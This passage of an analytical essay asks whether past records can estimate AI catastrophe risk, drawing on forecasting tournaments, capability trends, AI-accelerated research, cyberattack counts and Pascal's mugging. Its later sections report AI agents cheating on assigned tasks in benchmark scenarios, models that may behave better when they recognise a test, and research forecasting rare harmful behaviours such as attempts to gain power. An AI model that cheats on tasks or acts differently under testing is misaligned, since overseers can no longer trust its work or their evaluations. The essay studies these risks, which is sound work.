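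Kapoor and Narayanan describe some older alarms. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, which it said would help criminals hide their messages. It began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Fuzzers, which search for security flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed people for years. Nobody restricted them, and defenders have made them a standard tool.

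Their essay also includes technologies that did serious harm. Dynamite led to widespread terrorism, which helped bring about a large expansion of government surveillance, and internet worms were as costly as anyone could have feared. The essay's examples are few and hand-picked, so they do not give a rate of false alarms.

Even a complete list of past warnings would measure how readily people give warnings, not how dangerous new technologies are. Suppose one new technology in 100 is dangerous, and experts warn about every dangerous one and 20% of the harmless ones. About 95% of their warnings will be false, yet a technology they warn about has a nearly 5% chance of being dangerous, up from 1%. Some warnings also look false afterwards because people acted on them in time.

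Every warning of human extinction that anyone can look back on was false. If there had been 20 such warnings, and each were an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one is true would still be about 14%. The yearly alarms about AI are not independent, since most are about the same future event. People being alive in 2026 refutes only the warnings that gave an earlier date, and the date in Coxon's is still years away. Lenders who expected a Mexican devaluation seemed wrong for 22 years before it happened. But a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, so people should trust a forecaster less each time he or she postpones the date.

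The AI Futures Project's counterexample is Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the rapid spread of the virus in Wuhan, from "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project admits that it chose a case where the alarm was justified and could have cited the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 instead. But in March 2020 people could already see the cause of the danger, a virus spreading from person to person. The record of false alarms is a good reason to ignore a warning based only on how worried people are, but a much weaker reason to ignore one backed by evidence that a specific cause is already operating.

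### Earlier changes in economic growth

Economic history offers a few examples of process changes. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as a combination of three modes of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In a June 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson wrote that the economy was doubling every 15 years. He added that, if history was a guide, it might change within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years, making growth between 4 and 180 times as fast.

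The two past changes, the start of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industrial growth about 200 years ago, are too few to give a useful rate. Under Laplace's rule, two changes in the 2,000 centuries of our species' existence give a 0.15% chance of another in the next century. Starting the count after farming began leaves one change in about 100 centuries, which raises the chance to 2%. Counting doublings of the economy instead of centuries would give a far higher figure, because the economy doubles much faster than it used to. There is no obvious reason to prefer one unit over the other.

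Holden Karnofsky's essay *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth may have accelerated continuously rather than in separate modes. If so, the same process may have operated throughout, with more people producing more ideas, which increased output and supported more people. Statistical tests probably can't settle the question because the figures for early population and output are so rough.

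Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that because growth has increased greatly before, people should give some probability to another increase, even if they do not trust any explanation of why it increased or why it has been roughly constant since 1900. The report also suggests that AI could cause such an increase by allowing capital to replace labour. Standard economic models typically predict explosive growth in that case, because people can invest the output from capital in more capital.

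The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that such results depend on the precise value of one parameter. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K is the amount of capital, including AI, and a fixed share of output becomes new capital. If α is exactly 1, the economy grows at a constant rate. If α is 0.9, the growth rate halves each time capital increases a thousandfold, and if α is 1.1, it doubles. The objection therefore works against forecasts of endless acceleration, but it does not rule out the economy becoming a thousand times larger, very quickly, before growth slows much.

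Hanson's growth modes, if they are real, show that the process behind the whole economy can change. People who had seen only farming could not have predicted the speed of industrial growth from their own records. But this history cannot show that AI will cause the next change, or that faster growth is dangerous. Humanity survived both earlier changes, but after two trials without an extinction, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of one in the next trial. That number is useless as an estimate, and shows only that surviving two changes offers very little reassurance about a third.

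### Does every technology look exceptional at the time?

A common reply to this argument is that people always think their own technology is unlike anything before it. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) traces today's debates to 1990s science fiction and to Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity", in which AI would rapidly become superintelligent and transform human life. The paper calls it a scandal that this idea still shapes the discussion. The technology publisher O'Reilly also suggests that the common belief that AI is unprecedented may be wrong. AI researchers have overestimated how quickly they would make progress before. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months.

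This is a good reason to discount the feeling that AI is special, but a weak reply to the claim that AI would change particular conditions, since an idea from science fiction can still be true. People could have used the same argument to dismiss nuclear weapons in 1945. Expecting growth to remain slow also assumes that the present is exceptional, since earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, as Open Philanthropy notes.

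Applied to older technologies, the four conditions do not make all of them exceptional.

| Technology | Are people the most capable agents? | Is it a tool without goals? | Is adoption slow? | Are failures local and recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| The internet | Yes | Yes | Faster | Recoverable, but not always local |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with few owners | No |
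| AI in late 2026 | Yes, though not at every task | Less than before | Fast to try, slow to change work | So far |
| Advanced AI | Only if people can keep control | Probably not | Disputed | Disputed |

Electricity must have seemed extraordinary, but it left the conditions behind the older record largely in place, so the argument gives no reason to discard that record. Nuclear weapons did change those conditions, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude them from their bound.

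A sceptic can still object that people already worried about AI chose these four conditions, and that anyone with enough conditions to choose from could find one that a new invention breaks. After the printing press, for instance, scribes no longer copied every book by hand. But a condition is relevant only if it helped to keep past failures small, and these four probably did. People could switch off a dangerous machine because they were more capable than it was, and it had no goal that would lead it to resist. Slow adoption gave them time to notice problems while few people were exposed. When a failure was local, people elsewhere could help to repair the damage.

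## What measurements of AI since 2022 show about trends and breaks

Measurements can settle part of the dispute over whether AI is changing the conditions that produced past records. Different measurements track how capable AI systems are, how fast that capability is growing, and how much harm the systems have done. People often draw conclusions about one of these from another, for example by citing the lack of a catastrophe as evidence that progress is ordinary. By late 2026 the pace of progress had clearly changed at least once. No AI catastrophe had occurred, but reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks were rising fast.

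### Forecasts made in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

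| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes had the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so the experts' overall advantage is closer to their advantage on a single question. If the outcomes were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

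The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen production and carbon removal. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster thought machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert thought 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting these forecasts toward faster change because the AI forecasts were too conservative would have made them less accurate.

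Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

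The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. If 30 independent events each have a 2% chance, there is a 55% chance that none of them happens (0.98³⁰), in which case a rule that always predicts no change gets every question right. A good overall score can therefore hide complete failure on the few questions where the process is changing. The no-change rule was bound to fail on the AI questions because it predicted that test scores would stay at their 2022 level. Extending a trend did not help much with the Olympiad either, because no AI system had won a medal there by 2022, so there was no trend in medals to extend.

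In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy over three years and their beliefs about the various risks of the next 75 were all close to zero. The superforecasters' errors about AI are a reason to distrust their expectation of slow progress, but they do not show whose estimate of extinction risk is better. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%.

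### The break of 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

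A forecaster who started from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 and added 6 points a year would have predicted about 146 for June 2026. The best public model that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162. Extending a trend is better than assuming no change, but it also fails when the trend breaks.

A break in a graph is easy to see once you know where to look, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well different curves predict later data. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, to each of four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to early data only, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends to fit old data but predicts badly scores poorly.

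Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the index itself, a composite of mathematics tests, and the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. Overall, a pair of straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so the data are not enough to determine a precise growth rate.

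The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, followed a single straight line throughout. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers.

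This change was detectable within months, whereas a change in the rate of disasters can take decades to detect. By December 2024, three months after the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 scored about 143, with a margin of error of about two points. That was some six points above the old trend line drawn from GPT-4. Because developers release new models every few weeks, capability can be measured as often as a forecaster needs.

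Another break may have occurred in 2026. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. That is 11.5 points above Fable 5's score five months earlier, whereas the trend since 2024 implied a gain of about 6. A single jump of 6 points or a doubling of the growth rate would explain this almost equally well, and five months of scores are not enough to choose between them. After three years, the jump would put the index 48 points above its June level, and the doubling would put it 84 points above.

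High scores also do not guarantee good work. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

A faster trend would matter more if AI were causing it, because each improvement could then help produce the next. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks looking for such an effect at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

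The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
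| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR also says that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Benchmarks are becoming less able to measure improvement, because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to score higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with public models.

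Outsiders cannot check the main conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The public evidence is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The speed-up also surprised people close to the subject, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

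In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument uses effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older algorithms.

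Suppose growth in computing power supplied a third of past progress and has not sped up. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must then improve 2.5 times as fast. If computing power supplied half, they must improve three times as fast. Developing new algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to do between 6 and 9 times as much. Cotra uses a slightly wider range and raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

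Anthropic's staff say informally that AI speeds them up about 12-fold, which matches this result but is weak support for it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The calculation is also sensitive to the figure used for overall progress. If progress was only 1.4 times as fast, as the figure for all developers suggests, the same model implies that researchers got about three times as much done.

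Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation rests on about one year of faster progress at one company. Löffler's house-price model had a similar flaw when he fitted it only to the long boom, because it then predicted that booms last. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so there is no good reason to assume that the acceleration will fade either.

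The estimate is also relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is progress at twice the earlier rate, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. With a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, a company can honestly report a factor above or below 2. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had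 met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. Its own index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and although AI was writing most of the company's production code, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, the closest Google had been to the leading models since February.

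The two findings can both be true. Companies may differ in how they use AI, and AI could be contributing even where the pace is steady. If new ideas get harder to find, a company may need more help from AI each year just to maintain its old pace. That might also explain why, a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. METR's finding is somewhat better evidence than either statement, because METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions. But a doubling at one company does not establish a doubling across the industry.

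### A low level of harm and the reason for it

On 20 October 2026 METR published another review, of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

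A risk that is low because models have limited capability stays low only while that limit holds, just as the Swiss franc stayed calm only while the central bank kept its exchange-rate floor. Between July and November, the best score of any public Anthropic model on Epoch's index rose from about 162 to 174. That gain is as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which took nearly two years. METR's judgement about July is therefore weak evidence about models released since. The gain does not show that these models are dangerous, because the index does not show at what score a model could cause a catastrophe.

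Cheating is a milder failure that happens often enough to be counted. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios that test whether AI agents cheat on assigned tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
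| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and two Google models differ almost eightfold. A rate for "AI" as a whole would therefore depend on which models people used. If 90% of tasks went to a model that cheats 0.8% of the time and 10% to one that cheats 50.9% of the time, the average would be 5.8%. An even split would raise the average to 26% without any change in either model.

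Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of tasks, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks. Rates in everyday use may be lower, because testers choose scenarios in which cheating is possible and tempting. They could also be higher for models that behave better when they recognise a test.

### Cyberattacks and what the counts leave out

Computer crime provides the largest record of harm. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, lists 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025, and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 total.

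These are counts of published reports, so they may reflect growing interest in AI among journalists and security firms. That interest is a weaker explanation for the change in how attackers use AI. AI itself carried out part of the attack in none of the reported cases from 2024, 16% of those from 2025 and 45% of those from 2026. The evidence for individual cases varies, and only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers.

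In polls, the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise between June, when Claude Fable 5 came out, and September (Edelman, *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). This evidence is useful because polls do not depend on which attacks get into the news. But polls would miss a rise in attacks on companies if their customers never heard about the attacks, and this polling ended just before the number of reported attacks jumped.

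In the first 16 days of October, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate, too large a difference to be chance. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though nobody has established how many. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

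The process that produces attacks can change even when the attacks are familiar. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and earns the criminal $10,000 when it does, an average of $10 per attempt. If each attempt costs $20, the attack loses money, but if AI cuts the cost to $1, each attempt earns $9 on average. The method and its success rate haven't changed, but the number of breaches can rise enormously. A company that estimated its risk from the years when attacks were expensive would be wrong, even though it had seen every technique before. In a report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) similarly argues that the main danger is attackers working faster and against more targets with fewer resources, rather than new ways to break in.

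The centre's finding also gives some reason for optimism, because companies already know how to stop most of these attacks. Some sceptics had gone further and pointed out that an AI model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview had been released without a catastrophe. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. A few months without a catastrophe after one release are little evidence that the risk is low. If such a release had a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within a year, spread evenly over the year, the chance of no catastrophe in the first three months would still be 97%.

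Counts can also rise because people are looking harder. In June 2026 major software organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had given the model to companies such as Microsoft and Apple so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals did. An estimate of how often software is faulty, if based on these counts, would have jumped while much of the software was becoming safer.

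The opposite error is to miss events that have already happened. In 2026 Anthropic searched records of its own model tests for security incidents, using AI agents to save time. The search missed a set of tests in which the models turned out to have internet access. When the company reviewed those tests, it found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. A count of such incidents made before August would have been too low, for reasons unrelated to how the models behaved.

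### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Developers would like to know about a dangerous behaviour before they observe it. A developer might test a model on 1,000 questions before release, and the public might then ask it a billion. If all 1,000 test answers are harmless, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or three million in a billion.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, describes a way to get more information from the same tests. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a question that gets a harmless answer today might get a harmful one if asked again. Researchers can estimate this chance for each question by asking it many times or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They can then use questions that got a harmless answer but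 came close to getting a harmful one, instead of waiting for failures.

Jones and colleagues then apply extreme value theory to only the questions most likely to get a harmful answer, as Danielsson did for the largest currency losses. If p is the chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest of n questions, they find that −log p tends to shrink as a power of n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log p by about the same factor.

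For example, the riskiest of 100 test questions might have a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 a 1 in 10⁸ chance. The exponent has fallen by a fifth, from 10 to 8. If it keeps falling by a fifth with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will be about 4.1 for a million questions (8 × 0.8³), a chance of about 1 in 12,500. A developer would then expect harmful answers once people asked such questions thousands of times, even though none had appeared in the tests.

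The researchers tested forecasts of this kind for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power. The forecasts could predict risks for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they were based on, a large improvement on counting failures. But going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a millionfold increase, so forecasts for a whole deployment may still have to go well beyond the range the researchers checked.

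The method also assumes that the public's questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Criminals try different wordings until one works and then share it, so a question that would appear once in a billion test questions may arrive thousands of times in a day. The forecast applies only to the model tested, because an update can change which questions are dangerous. A developer could reduce the first problem by including questions from people trying to misuse the model, and the second by repeating the tests for each version. Neither would cover a use nobody had thought of when the tests were written.

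### How insurers responded

Insurers have money at stake in whether past losses are a guide to losses from AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three of them, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026.

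Part of the problem is that insurers have few past claims to count. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry was more worried about correlated losses. He said insurers could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for one AI provider's mistake that caused losses at 1,000 or 10,000 companies at once.

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the bill will almost always be between $7 million and $13 million. If the customers all use the same model and lose money only when a single fault hits them all, the expected bill is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The insurer could not tell which case it faced from several years of individual customers'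 claims, as buyers of mortgage securities discovered in 2008.

The exclusions show that insurers doubt they can price AI risk, not that they think AI is especially dangerous. Others have been willing to try, mostly by offering narrower cover. In May 2025 the company Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. Such a policy insures against a change in the process itself, and Armilla can test each tool before setting the price.

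## What probability to use when no record applies

An insurer can refuse to cover a risk that it can't price, but a government can't avoid making a decision about AI, because leaving the technology alone is also a decision. Whether that decision is a good one depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the old records don't settle. But if people may dismiss any record by saying that the world has changed, they can give any disaster they fear whatever probability they like.

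Suppose a campaigner claims that a new type of phone mast could wipe out humanity. Older masts have a clean record, but this one uses a new frequency. The campaigner puts the chance that the record no longer applies at 1%, and the chance of extinction in that case at 10%. The formula for allowing for a change of process then gives a risk of one in 1,000, or eight million expected deaths, which would easily justify a ban. The arithmetic is correct, but the campaigner made up both probabilities and could do the same for any new product.

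### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But many people make decisions by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the threatened number is large enough, even a minute chance that the threat is real outweighs the five dollars. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward, however unlikely, is infinite.

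Yudkowsky argues that as the stranger threatens to kill more people, the probability that the threat is real may not fall fast enough to offset the additional deaths. In one mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, but some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Even if that arrow took 20 bits to describe, it would make the hypothesis only about a million times less likely.

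Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 with a promise instead of a threat. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022), picks up the story just after Pascal has lost his wallet. Pascal valued the wallet as much as one happy day, and he had put the chance that the mugger could do magic at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promised him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal accepted. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger would have promised more.

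### Discounting weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that people should move a rough estimate towards what experience has taught them to expect, and move it further the rougher it is. The beer-rating website BeerAdvocate did something similar by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, its average score, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, while one with a hundred scored 4.88.

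Suppose that, in someone's experience, the value of actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mugger says that handing over the money is worth X, but this estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Karnofsky weights each of the two by the inverse of its variance, which gives

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

A claimed value of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claimed value of 10 about 0.1, and a claimed value of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger's promise is worth less as it gets larger. Independent evidence can raise the value of a large claim, but a lot of evidence is needed. If 100 unrelated estimates of this kind all came to 10, the result would be 5.

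Toby Ord objected in the comments that a bell curve is the wrong starting belief in the mugger's case. Under a bell curve, the chance that an action is worth more than ten standard deviations is about one in 10²³, and hardly any evidence could overcome such odds. If the tail were as heavy as the one Danielsson and Zhou found for American stocks, the chance would be about one in 9,000, which good evidence could overcome.

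Karnofsky's method has a bigger problem when the process has changed, because the experience it relies on is itself a past record. The Swiss franc's jump in January 2015 was about 230 standard deviations by one common risk model. If a trader had received a rough warning of such a jump and adjusted it with this formula, using the calm period under the exchange-rate floor as experience, the predicted jump would have shrunk to 1/230 of a standard deviation. Karnofsky does not claim that people can apply the formula mechanically. He says he trusts his intuitions more than the formula, and that he can't usefully quantify what experience should lead a donor to expect.

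Russell asks whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. Doing so can raise the reward a mugger has to promise, but it does not stop the muggings. Suppose half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, the rest have a one in 10²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. When he thinks he has met one of the more honest ones, the true average chance is only about half his estimate. He should therefore refuse an offer that seems worth 1.5 wallets, since it is worth 0.75, but still accept one that seems worth 100. When a mugger looks especially dishonest, Pascal's estimate is about 5,000 times too low, so he should accept that offer too.

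Pascal's mugging may not matter for AI, because it requires a tiny probability as well as high stakes. According to a reference entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people often misapply the term to cases that only have high stakes. Recommending surgery to avoid a 5% chance of death, for example, is not a Pascal's mugging. However, a risk can be large while one person's influence on it is minute. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger no longer claims magical powers and instead appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday act, such as buying a stranger a pint, will affect humanity's whole future. So even when a catastrophe is reasonably likely, people also need to know how much a particular measure would reduce the risk.

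### The case against using probabilities of AI extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification beyond a probability estimate. In their example, if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

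Narayanan and Kapoor say that the value of a count of past cases as evidence depends on how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can accept. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

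A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

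When no record applies, the probability has to come from personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read forecasters' explanations and found no quantitative models, only the sort of speculation that anyone might engage in.

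Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth. The other does too, except when the true probability is below ε = 0.01, in which case they report ε. Their forecasts therefore differ on only one event in 100, and only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the honest forecaster's average advantage is of the order of ε². Scores vary by chance with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N events has a standard error of √(0.1/N). To make this smaller than ε², N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and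 outcome, the advantage is of the order of ε³, and N rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, which adds a lot of noise. If both predicted the same events, about 100,000 events would be enough under either score. A test made up of rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for 300 events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three that is enough to reject the 1% forecast. So exaggeration of small risks is fairly easy to detect with questions about rare events, though it is hard to detect with ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's more serious objection is that skill at forecasting elections, or even rare storms, is little evidence of skill at forecasting the end of humanity.

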